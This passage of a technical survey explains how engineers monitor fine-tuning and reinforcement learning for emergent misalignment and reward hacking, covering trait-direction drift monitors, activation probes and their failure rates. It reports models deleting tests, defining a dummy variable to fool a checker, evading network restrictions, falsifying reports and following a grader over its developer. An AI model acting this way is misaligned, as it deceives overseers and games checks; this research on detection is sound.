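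Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character makes bad car advice more likely, but it also brings out the character's other behaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite an earlier finding by Soligo and colleagues that training reaches general misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning-rate schedules on risky financial advice, but found no run that behaved much better at the same or a lower training loss. The cause is still in dispute. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, note that the competing explanations are hard to test against each other because they rest on different models, datasets and training setups.

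This fault resembles a shortcut, but it lies in how far the learned behaviour spreads, not in a cue in the input. An engineer can edit a hospital tag out of an X-ray, but the questions about cars contain no such cue to remove. The training answers are also bad, whereas the labels on the X-rays were correct. Even a model that learned to give bad answers only to questions about cars would give dangerous advice about brakes.

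### When the change appears

Models tend to learn easy shortcuts early in training, but emergent misalignment seems to appear late. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps and compared their checkpoints with those of the same models trained on secure code. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned with both random seeds. In the seven runs that became misaligned, the model had already acquired an average of 93% of the insecure-coding skill (range 75% to 100%) by the last checkpoint at which its misalignment did not differ significantly from that of the secure-code model.

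How late the change appears depends partly on the test's sensitivity. Schreiber and Goldstein scored 720 completions per model, so a small change could have begun before it became statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues found a more gradual change, with misalignment usually growing as the training loss fell.

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that smaller models, including some with only 0.5 billion parameters, can also become misaligned when fine-tuned on other datasets designed to produce the effect. Researchers can therefore study monitoring on models that take little compute to train.

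### Measuring the misbehaviour

To measure emergent misalignment, researchers usually ask the fine-tuned model open-ended questions and have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 on both alignment with human values and coherence. The misalignment rate is the share of answers that score below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

This rate is a rough measure that depends on the questions, the judge and the thresholds. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that in the original study, eight questions chosen for their interesting results gave a rate of 20%, while 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in what they did wrong. A monitor that predicts only the overall rate can't show these differences.

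### Persona vectors and persona features

Testing every checkpoint this way takes a lot of compute, because the model has to write answers and a judge has to score them. Reading the activations takes less. In 2025, Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed doing this with persona vectors, which are directions in the activations for character traits such as evil. They find each vector by comparing the model's activations when prompted to show the trait and when prompted to suppress it. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that these vectors predict and control the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning.

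*Where is the Mind?* also gives a reason this can work. Some fine-tuning methods can, in effect, add the same vector $b$ to a model's activations on every input. If $b = \alpha v$, where $v$ is the persona vector and $\alpha$ is a number, then fine-tuning does the same thing as steering.

Using one fixed vector throughout a run assumes that the direction keeps its meaning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) supports this assumption. Directions taken from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B still steered the finished chat model, after far more training than a typical fine-tuning run. But the best direction for a trait kept changing during pretraining, so an old vector may still work but no longer be the most accurate.

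Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to search for relevant directions instead of choosing a trait. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activation rose most after fine-tuning on bad data, then steered the model with each one. The feature with the strongest effect activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the fine-tuned models' misbehaviour.

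This feature was more sensitive than the behavioural test. When 5% of the training examples were bad, its activation rose substantially, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. However, these results compare finished models trained on different mixtures. They suggest that the feature could give early warning within a single run, but they don't show how early the warning would come.

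### Seven directions and 115 prompts

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues developed a monitor for use during fine-tuning in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They use seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. The procedure has four steps:

1. Extract the directions from the original model. For each trait, write five instructions to show it and five to do the opposite, and combine each with 30 questions. This gives 150 activations of each kind, read at the last input token in one layer. The direction $d_t$ is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1.
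2. Every ten training steps, run 115 prompts that do not mention the traits, and average the activations at the same layer. The model doesn't need to write any answers.
3. Compute how far the average $\bar h^{(k)}$ at checkpoint $k$ has moved along each direction from its starting point $\bar h^{(0)}$, relative to the length of $\bar h^{(0)}$:

$$\Delta_t^{(k)} = \frac{(\bar h^{(k)} - \bar h^{(0)}) \cdot d_t}{\lVert \bar h^{(0)} \rVert}$$

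4. Give the seven results, called the drift vector, to a regressor, a statistical model that predicts the misalignment rate. Flag the checkpoint if the prediction exceeds 6%.

Suppose the original average has length 20 and scores 6 along the harmlessness direction. If the score falls to 1, the harmlessness entry in the drift vector is $(1-6)/20 = -0.25$.

To train the regressor to relate drift to behaviour, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four calibration datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mostly benign mixture with some harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics problems. They used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. They measured each checkpoint's misalignment rate with 72 questions and fitted a separate regressor for each model.

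A single combination of the seven directions accounted for 78.6% of the variation in the final drift vectors. Movement along it mostly meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. But the distance a model moved along it was not enough to identify a dangerous model. Two runs of LLaMA 3.1 8B moved equally far, but their misalignment rates were 4.0% and 29.2%.

### Results on new datasets

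They tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from fine-tuning runs on three other datasets. They counted the 217 checkpoints with a measured misalignment rate above 6% as dangerous. The table compares the monitor with simpler signals, using a separate regressor to turn each signal into a prediction.

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed (%) | Safe checkpoints flagged (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seven trait directions | 1.8 | 2.0 |
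| Main line of drift only | 18.9 | 4.8 |
| "Evil" persona vector | 3.7 | 25.5 |
| Size of the change in activations | 24.0 | 2.0 |
| Seven directions found from the drift itself | 18.0 | 2.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 31.8 | 19.9 |
| Training loss | 47.0 | 15.9 |

The monitor missed four dangerous checkpoints and raised five false alarms. Its directions carry relevant information, because seven directions for unrelated traits, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and random directions missed 43.9%. Training loss was a poor signal, as one would expect when a model can fit the data equally well by learning different things.

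The result depends on the regressor. The monitor's figures come from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. With boosted trees, the same seven numbers gave a miss rate of 2.3% but a false alarm rate of 11.6%. With a linear regressor, the rates were 16.6% and 21.1%. On the calibration data, the random forest had slightly better balanced accuracy but boosted trees had a better AUC, so there was no clear reason to prefer the random forest.

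Two of the comparisons are also less decisive than they look. The autoencoder had only 256 features and trained for a few seconds on a small sample, so its 31.8% result is weak evidence about a dictionary as large as Wang and colleagues'. With boosted trees, the autoencoder's AUC was 0.975, close to the monitor's 0.989, so it could rank the checkpoints well, but its threshold was wrong. The persona vector used 20 prompts per checkpoint instead of 115, which may have made it noisier. With a random forest, it raised only 8.4% false alarms but missed 14.7% of dangerous checkpoints.

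The safe checkpoints were also fairly easy to identify. Of the 251, 156 came from runs on number sequences, a dataset that was meant to cause misalignment but didn't in these models. The other two datasets contained harmful advice. A monitor could therefore have scored well by distinguishing advice from numbers. Ruling this out required harmless training data that closely resembled the harmful data.

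### Matched benign and dangerous runs

Nghiem and colleagues created such data from narratives that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious alternative. They then fine-tuned each model on either 1,000 dangerous narratives or the 1,000 matching safe ones, with three seeds, and applied the existing regressors without refitting them. The table gives the average rates at the final checkpoints.

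| Model | Measured misalignment, dangerous / benign run (%) | Predicted misalignment, dangerous / benign run (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 26.4 / 0.0 | 14.7 / 4.3 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 22.2 / 0.0 | 16.3 / 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.4 / 0.5 | 6.4 / 2.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.7 / 0.0 | 16.3 / 0.6 |

Benign training also moved the activations a long way. In LLaMA, they drifted 72% as far in the benign runs as in the dangerous runs, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across all checkpoints, the monitor missed 6 of the 96 dangerous ones and flagged 2 of the 216 safe ones. Four of the misses were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints, all of which were close to the 6% threshold.

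This is better evidence than the original test that the monitor responds to the content of the training answers. The safe narratives could still have differed in length or style, which can matter a great deal. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated between risky and sound financial advice while fine-tuning a model with 14 billion parameters. About 40 sound examples seemed to remove the misalignment caused by the risky advice, and further risky advice did not bring it back. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers shortened them to match, risky advice could misalign the model again.

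Rao and colleagues also tried to detect misalignment during training from gradient size and sudden turns in the LoRA weights. Neither reliably coincided with the change in behaviour. In Nghiem and colleagues' comparison, the overall size of the LoRA update missed 50.2% of dangerous checkpoints. These parameter signals show that the model is changing but do not reliably predict how its behaviour will change.

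### No advance warning

Twenty-four test runs became dangerous. The monitor raised its first alarm before the measured misalignment rate crossed 6% in four of them, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. The median lead time was zero, and the mean was 0.4 training steps. The regressor learns to predict the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, so a perfect one would always have a lead time of zero. Training it to predict the rate 20 steps ahead could give advance warning, but Nghiem and colleagues did not try this.

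The crossing point is uncertain. Four misaligned answers out of 72 give a rate of 5.6%, and five give 6.9%, so one answer can change when a run is counted as dangerous.

The monitor's main advantage is therefore that it takes less work to run than the behavioural test. At each checkpoint, the monitor processes 115 prompts, whereas the test needs 72 written answers and two judgements of each. If the monitor misses few enough dangerous checkpoints, an engineer could run it at every checkpoint and run the full test only after an alarm.

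### Where the calibration fails

The error rates changed considerably when Nghiem and colleagues applied the monitor under other conditions:

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed (%) | Safe checkpoints flagged (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reworded instructions for extracting the directions | 8.8 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning of all parameters instead of LoRA | 21.7 | 0.0 |
| Unseen model, Phi-4 14B | 0.0 | 7.4 |
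| Unseen model, Qwen 2.5 14B | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B after recalibration on its own runs | 16.4 | 0.0 |
| Starting model already misaligned | 100.0 | 0.0 |

All these figures come from monitors that use random forests. The linear regressor did worse in the main test, but with it the monitor missed 34.5% on the unseen Qwen model, compared with 100% with the random forest. An engineer with a new model can't know in advance whether it will behave like Phi-4 or like Qwen, or which regressor will transfer better.

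When all parameters were fine-tuned, drift leveled off within ten steps instead of building up over about 60, as it did with LoRA. The regressors then predicted rates that were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold to 3.5% would have cut misses to 8.9%, but the researchers needed the true labels to find that threshold.

Longer training caused the opposite problem, false alarms. In runs of 626 steps, an alarm based only on the main line of drift flagged about 69% of checkpoints from harmless training. Another version also used the step number and the average drift per step, and its calibration data included a long harmless run. It caught every dangerous checkpoint and flagged at most 2.8% of the harmless ones in any model.

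Recalibration did not solve the problem of a misaligned starting model. With a threshold of 10% misaligned answers, the recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint. The most balanced results came at a threshold of about 22%, where it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of the others. At that threshold, however, a model that gave a misaligned answer to one question in five counted as safe. Recalibration probably failed because the drift vector measures change since the start of fine-tuning, and a model that already behaves badly can continue to do so without changing much.

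Calibration also requires examples of the fault. Nghiem and colleagues removed every dataset of harmful advice from an enlarged calibration set, then tested the monitor on harmful advice. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme sports data, it missed 68.0%, including every dangerous checkpoint for three of the four models. Two of those three models had no calibration checkpoints above 6%, and the other had only three. A random forest's predictions are averages of the rates in its calibration data, so it can never raise an alarm if none of those rates is above 6%.

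An engineer therefore has to misalign several copies of the model on purpose before using the monitor on a real run. This takes little compute for a model with 7 billion parameters and 1,000 training examples, but much more for a very large one. The engineer also has to guess which kinds of bad data to use and choose which of the seven directions to monitor. Even a sensible selection of directions can fail. Monitoring only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility led to the same decisions as monitoring all seven, but monitoring only harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking missed every dangerous checkpoint of LLaMA.

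## Watching reinforcement learning for rewarded but unintended behaviour

Nghiem and colleagues' monitor tracks a model while it learns to imitate written answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be another language model or a program that runs tests. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns reward without achieving the intended goal, such as deleting a failing test instead of fixing the code.

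A hack in reinforcement learning is the counterpart of a shortcut in a classifier. An X-ray classifier can lower its loss as much by using a hospital tag as by using signs of disease, and a coding model can raise its reward as much by deleting a test as by repairing the program. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar parallel between Zech and colleagues' pneumonia classifier and language models that pursue their grader's approval.

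The arithmetic of training shows why the reward can't reveal the difference. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common RL method, has the model make $K$ attempts at the same task and gives each attempt $i$ an advantage, which is its reward $R_i$ minus the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} R_j$$

Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. Suppose the reward is 1 if no test fails and 0 otherwise. Out of 16 attempts, two repair the program, two delete the failing tests, and 12 leave tests failing. The average reward is 0.25, so the repairs and the deletions each get an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Training reinforces both, and the reward curve rises whether the model learns to repair programs or to delete tests.

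Unlike the tag, which is in the data from the first batch, a hack has no effect on training until the model happens to try it, which can be at any point in a run. But every batch produces transcripts of what the model did, so an engineer can look for hacks in the text before examining any activations.

### Two runs of Diplomacy

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) analysed two RL runs in which Qwen3-235B, an open language model, learned to play Diplomacy. In this board game, seven powers negotiate, make alliances and compete for territory. Each run had 25 batches of 128 games, making 6,400 games across the two runs. The model kept improving in one run and stopped improving in the other.

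The researchers fed Qwen3's transcripts to a different model, Gemma 3, instead of looking inside Qwen3 itself. They read Gemma's activations with an existing sparse autoencoder that has about 262,000 features. A feature that responds to threats would show how often Qwen3 makes threats, but not how it comes to make them. Because Gemma and the autoencoder never change, nobody has to match features between checkpoints or run a null step. However, the method can't detect anything that leaves no trace in the transcript.

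The researchers looked for features whose activation on the model's own words and actions rose or fell over the run. One group of features showed that the model, which was playing France, increasingly adopted a Napoleonic persona with royal titles. Activation of two of these features rose sharply at batch 13, although the reward did not depend on titles.

The rewards in the two runs were similar until batch 9. To see whether the features separated the runs earlier, the researchers trained a classifier on 20 features to tell which run a game came from. Its AUC rose above 0.8 around batch 6 and was nearly perfect after batch 9. Most of the signal came from one feature, which responds to correct use of the command that ends a phase of the game. Only the model in the successful run learned to use this command.

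The lead time was three batches, or 12% of a run. But the comparison required the successful run as a reference. The feature stayed roughly constant in the unsuccessful run, so an engineer with only that run would have seen no change. The classifier also doesn't show which run is better, because any consistent difference in style would let it separate them. Someone would have had to look at the feature and realise that a model that can't end a phase will do badly. Counting successful uses of the command would then probably have worked just as well. The comparison also used only one run of each kind, so it doesn't show how far apart two successful runs would have drifted.

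The unsuccessful run had failed to learn a skill, and the reward hacking occurred in the successful run. Capturing a supply centre, the kind of territory that decides who wins, earned 1 point, and sending a message during a movement phase earned 0.02. Fifty messages therefore earned as much as the basic reward for capturing a centre. Late in training, the model sent more and more duplicate messages. It also wrote more duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both trends.

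Yan and colleagues conclude that a hack can spread to similar actions that earn no reward. The duplicate diary entries may have another explanation, because GRPO applies the same advantage to everything the model did in a game. If games with many duplicate messages also happened to contain duplicate diary entries, training would have reinforced those entries even if the model had not generalised from messages to the diary. A comparison run without the message bonus would show whether the duplicates depended on it at all. Either way, a monitor that checked only rewarded actions would have missed the duplicate diary entries. The researchers noticed them while reading transcripts by hand, after a feature had led them to the duplicate messages.

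### Whether people can use the features

A monitor is useful only if someone can act on its output. Yan and colleagues turned features and groups of related features into hypotheses about how the model's behaviour changed. For comparison, they had language models summarise the games and propose hypotheses from the summaries. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated whether each hypothesis was worth exploring. Language models and 32 people then judged which excerpt in each pair of short excerpts came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis to help them.

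| Source of the hypotheses | Developers' rating (0 to 1) | Helped language models | Helped people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries of games | 0.90 | 3 of 14 | 1 of 6 |
| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 | not tested |
| Groups of features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 | 7 of 12 |

The developers rated the summaries highest, but the summaries helped least. The summaries describe strategies that unfold over a whole game, so short excerpts put them at a disadvantage. The test with language models also favoured the features, since one excerpt in each pair came from text where the feature was active.

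Some hypotheses made people worse at the task. One about foreign languages lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, and Yan and colleagues note that several of its excerpts contained no foreign language. Another raised accuracy by 52 points. Each hypothesis received about 15 responses on average, so the individual figures are very uncertain.

The researchers also added ten of the behaviours to the instructions of an untrained model. Its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7, with ten games in each condition. They report a p-value of 0.006, but their means and spreads give about 0.06 with ten games per condition, and 0.006 only with 20. They did not use the features to monitor or change a training run in progress, which they describe as the stronger test.

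### When a probe adds something to the transcript

A probe on the trained model's activations might catch a hack that doesn't show up in its text. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built such a monitor for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on answers that exploit weaknesses in how a grader scores them. They trained a classifier on autoencoder features from the last four layers to tell the two versions apart. The monitor averages the classifier's output over all the tokens in a response and flags the response if the average is at least 0.5.

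The researchers tested the monitor on model versions fine-tuned on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples, which the classifier had not seen. The monitor's average output generally rose with the share of hacking examples. They also compared its decisions on individual responses with GPT-4o's verdicts, using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flags. For models trained on any hacking examples, the score ranged from 0.76 to 0.96.

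These scores are hard to interpret without knowing what share of answers GPT-4o labelled as hacks. If the share was 80%, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of $2 \times 0.8 / (1 + 0.8) = 0.89$. The classifier also learned which version of the model produced the activations, so it may respond to differences in style as well as to hacking. GPT-4o labelled the answers from their text alone, so a hack that the monitor caught but that was not evident in the text would count as a false alarm.

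Wilhelm and colleagues call their signal early, meaning early in a response. In Llama, the signal was strongest at the start of the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. A monitor that read only the opening of each response would therefore work much better for Llama than for Qwen. They compared separately trained models, not checkpoints of one run, so their results don't show how many training steps of warning the signal would give.

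In a small experiment from 2026, a probe detected reward hacking almost perfectly but was nearly useless. The model was trained on arithmetic problems with a grader that had a planted bug, which made it also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. The 0.5-billion-parameter model never discovered the bug. The experimenter then made the problems harder, put that wrong result in the prompt as a supposed earlier answer, and included an example of copying it. Within about five training steps, the model copied the number every time.

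Checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt identified every hack. A probe distinguished hacked answers from honest ones with an AUC of 0.998, but the size of the answer alone gave an AUC of 0.98. Before the model began to write, the probe was close to chance, with an AUC of 0.57. The experimenter then changed the grader to require written working, hoping for a disguised hack that only a probe could catch, but the model learned to do the arithmetic instead. The experiment used one small model on one task, with a single run of each kind.

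The two results are compatible. Wilhelm and colleagues show that activations contain a signal of hacking, and the arithmetic experiment shows that the text can contain the same signal in a form that is easier to check. A probe could add something under these conditions:

- The text doesn't settle the question. For example, the model may give a correct answer that it looked up instead of working out, or the reward may depend on a judge's opinion, with no right answer to compare against.
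- The model tries the concealed hack often enough for training to reinforce it.
- The probe's training labels come from something other than the text, such as a hack that the experimenters planted and can verify.

A fair comparison would give the same transcripts to a probe and to a careful reader, and count the hacks that only the probe finds. A probe that finds no additional hacks could still be worthwhile if it takes less computation than having another language model read every transcript.

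### What Anthropic reports about its own training

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes how Anthropic monitored the model's RL training using both transcripts and activations. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, summarised transcripts of several hundred thousand training episodes and rated how concerning they were. Researchers then read the summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

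The model tried to get around network restrictions to download data that would let it skip the work in about 0.05% of episodes, and succeeded in about 0.01% of episodes. Someone who read 100 random transcripts would have had about a 5% chance of seeing an attempt, so monitoring for rare hacks requires automation.

To monitor the activations, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot of the model and chose features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and unsafe behaviour. They periodically sampled transcripts and flagged those where a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% compared with a calibration set. This threshold flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts for each feature, so most flags will be uninteresting. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those where, for instance, the model was only reading about deception. People reviewed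 the most worrying groups. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems this revealed, but never used the activations directly as a training signal.

In one flagged episode, a "strategic manipulation" feature activated while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria. In another, the model had to delete files, but a bug in the environment left it without the tool to do so. It emptied the files instead, and a feature for guilt over wrongdoing activated. Anthropic considered the solution valid but worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions.

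Other episodes seemed to involve unwritten reasoning about the grader. One task prohibited macros, but the model used them anyway and defined a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true, which had no function in the program. Anthropic used a second model, trained to describe activations in words, to interpret the first model's activations. The descriptions mentioned a trick to mislead a checker, although the first model's own text did not. In another case, the model was told not to modify test files but deleted one, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens.

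These descriptions can contain invented details. In the second case, no autoencoder feature for awareness of a grader appeared, possibly because the autoencoder was too small. Anthropic did not test whether the hidden reasoning affected what the model did. A good reader could have caught the suspicious actions, a pointless variable and a missing file, from the two transcripts alone. The activations also suggested a motive for these actions, which helps in judging how serious the problem is.

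Tracking features over time proved harder than using them to flag episodes. Anthropic found that the model cheated on tasks more after post-training than before, but researchers had difficulty tracing the changes in behaviour to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training. A feature could become more active while its influence shrank. Strongly amplifying a feature for unsafe code also unexpectedly made the model stop searching for credentials and refuse, so high activation of such a feature can accompany either a violation or a refusal.

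Later system cards report more on models' awareness of graders. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an activation monitor that found signs of this awareness in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. They also summarise Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which reports that linear probes in Fable 5 could distinguish environments that were easier to hack from harder ones. This distinction grew over training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. Steering the model against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward.

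Unlike the Mythos Preview examples, the steering result is evidence that the representation matters. But steering can also lower the reward just by disrupting the model, so the size of the drop means little without a comparison with steering in random directions.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Awareness of a grader is harmless if the model would do the same thing anyway. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, measure reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, since a model might skip difficult tests out of a narrow habit, without representing a grader, and a reward-seeking model behaves well whenever it expects good behaviour to earn reward.

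*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, gives a simple example. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number but stray metadata indicated that a grader would reward even numbers.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is an unreliable test, because a capable model may recognise the set-up and choose whatever it expects the evaluators to prefer. The researchers therefore change the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented news articles, memos and textbooks. They make two copies of a checkpoint. One learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones, and the other learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of answers with double quotation marks, the measure is

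$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader: double, users: single}) - R(\text{grader: single, users: double}).$$

If the copies use double quotation marks in 80% and 30% of their answers, the gap is 50 percentage points in favour of the grader's preference. The documents have to contrast the grader's preference with someone else's. If they described only the grader's, the model might infer that users share it and adopt the style to please them.

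To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader. They also tested a version that another group had trained to hack rewards. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

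They then applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap between the grader and every other party grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps between pairs of other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. The grader's gap clearly grew on short programming tasks, but the results were mixed on two of the four main sets.

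Another test examined honesty instead of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task (%) | Documents: grader rewards honesty (%) | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
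| Early in RL | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Late in RL | 87 | 9 | 78 |

The documents also described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference to the grader, so the late checkpoint mostly followed the grader's preference over its developer's. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports. The late checkpoint could have looked excellent on an ordinary honesty test if the model predicted that the grader would reward honesty.

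This is the same kind of evidence as swapping a tag on an X-ray. However, a later checkpoint may also be better at absorbing documents or recalling them while it works. The comparisons between other parties don't fully rule this out, because if the model has a steady preference for the grader and none between users and leadership, better recall would widen only the gaps that involve the grader. The researchers examined this and other explanations and concluded that none accounts for the rise. Still, the trend comes from a single training run, and the honesty tests compare only two of its checkpoints.

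Højmark and colleagues argue that developers should audit checkpoints for reward-seeking during training. Their full procedure takes too much work to run often, because it requires fine-tuning 36 copies of each checkpoint, each on about 20 million tokens of documents. An engineer could instead run it on a few checkpoints to check whether a simpler signal rises along with the gap. Counting explicit remarks about graders might not work as that signal, because the early and late o3 checkpoints made such remarks at almost the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts, in separate tests designed to reveal reward-seeking.

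## Deciding what to change after a warning

When a monitor flags a checkpoint, the engineer can carry on, stop the run, or change the data, the hyperparameters, the architecture or the network's weights. Every option has drawbacks, so the choice depends on how likely the warning is to be right.

### What a warning is worth

The monitor in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2.0% of safe ones. If a share $p$ of all checkpoints is dangerous, the share of its flags that are correct is

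$$\frac{0.982\,p}{0.982\,p + 0.020\,(1-p)}.$$

In the test, 46% of checkpoints were dangerous, because the researchers used training data meant to cause misalignment. An engineer who fine-tunes on ordinary data should expect far fewer. For 10,000 checkpoints, the formula gives:

| Share of checkpoints that are dangerous | Dangerous and flagged | Safe but flagged | Flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
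| 46% | 4,517 | 108 | 98% |
| 5% | 491 | 190 | 72% |
| 1% | 98 | 198 | 33% |

The monitor is equally accurate in every row. But when only 1% of checkpoints are dangerous, there are 99 safe ones for each dangerous one, so false alarms on 2% of the safe checkpoints outnumber correct warnings on 98% of the dangerous ones. The error rates are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from 0.4% to 4.4%, so the 33% in the last row could be anything from 18% to 71%.

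Each checkpoint checked in a run is another chance for a false alarm. If each check had a 2% chance of a false alarm and errors were independent, the chance of at least one in a safe run with $n$ checkpoints would be $1 - 0.98^n$. That is 23% for the 13 checkpoints in each test run and 87% for 100 checkpoints. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so errors cluster and the true figures are probably lower. In the test, all five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they could also count as early warnings. None came from the runs that stayed safe, but there were only 12 of these, so the true rate could still be about 20% per run.

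### Confirming the cause first

If only a third of the flags are correct, an engineer who reacts to every flag will usually be trying to fix a fault that doesn't exist. A second test helps a lot if its errors are independent of the monitor's. A flag multiplies the odds of a fault by $0.982/0.020 = 49$, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into about 1 to 2. If the second test is ten times as likely to be positive for a real fault as for a sound checkpoint, a positive result raises the odds to about 5 to 1, a probability of about 83%.

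The most direct test is to edit the suspected cue. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) joined measurements of breast tumours to measurements of iris flowers, so that a network could use either to predict the label. Its test accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the four flower measurements, so it had relied partly on the flowers. An edit can also change a network's output just by looking unusual, which is why DeGrave and colleagues compared the effect of swapping X-ray markers with that of swapping random patches.

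If the engineer can't edit the suspected cause out of an input, they can instead use a matched run, which repeats the training without that cause. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels, Nanda and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on programming problems. The grader called a function named "run_tests" to check each solution, but they left a loophole that let the model replace the real tests by defining its own version of this function. In every run without a countermeasure, the model discovered the loophole within about 80 to 100 of the 200 training steps, and the final models exploited it in 79% of their answers. Models trained on the same problems without the loophole did so in about 0%.

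Each run took about three hours on four processors. A matched run of a very large model could cost too much, but the engineer could repeat a short stretch of training from a checkpoint saved before the alarm, or train a smaller model. Either way, the engineer needs more than one run of each kind. Wong and colleagues used three random seeds for each setting and report that a single run would often have led them to the wrong conclusion.

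If the test finds no reliance on the cue, the engineer can let the run continue and repeat the test at later checkpoints.

### Changing the data

Suppose the test confirms that the X-ray classifier relies on the hospital tag. Of 1,000 training images, 950 fit the pattern and 50 are exceptions, with 25 untagged diseased patients and 25 tagged healthy ones. The engineer could discard 450 images from each of the two large groups, which would remove the correlation but leave only 100 images. Giving each exception 19 times the weight would also remove the correlation and keep all the images, but the network might memorise the 50 exceptions. Collecting more exceptions is therefore better if the hospital has them.

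Zech and colleagues tested the effect of rebalancing with artificial cohorts drawn from two hospitals. The network trained with pneumonia equally common at both hospitals did better on images from Indiana than the one trained on the most unbalanced cohort, but worse on new images from the two training hospitals. A successful repair can therefore score worse on an ordinary validation set, so the engineer has to judge it on data where the cue doesn't predict the label.

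When the training data arrive in stages, the engineer may be able to find the stage that taught the network the cue. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the effect of a stage $S$ as

$$\tau_S = \gamma(\theta_K) - \gamma(\theta_K^{-S}).$$

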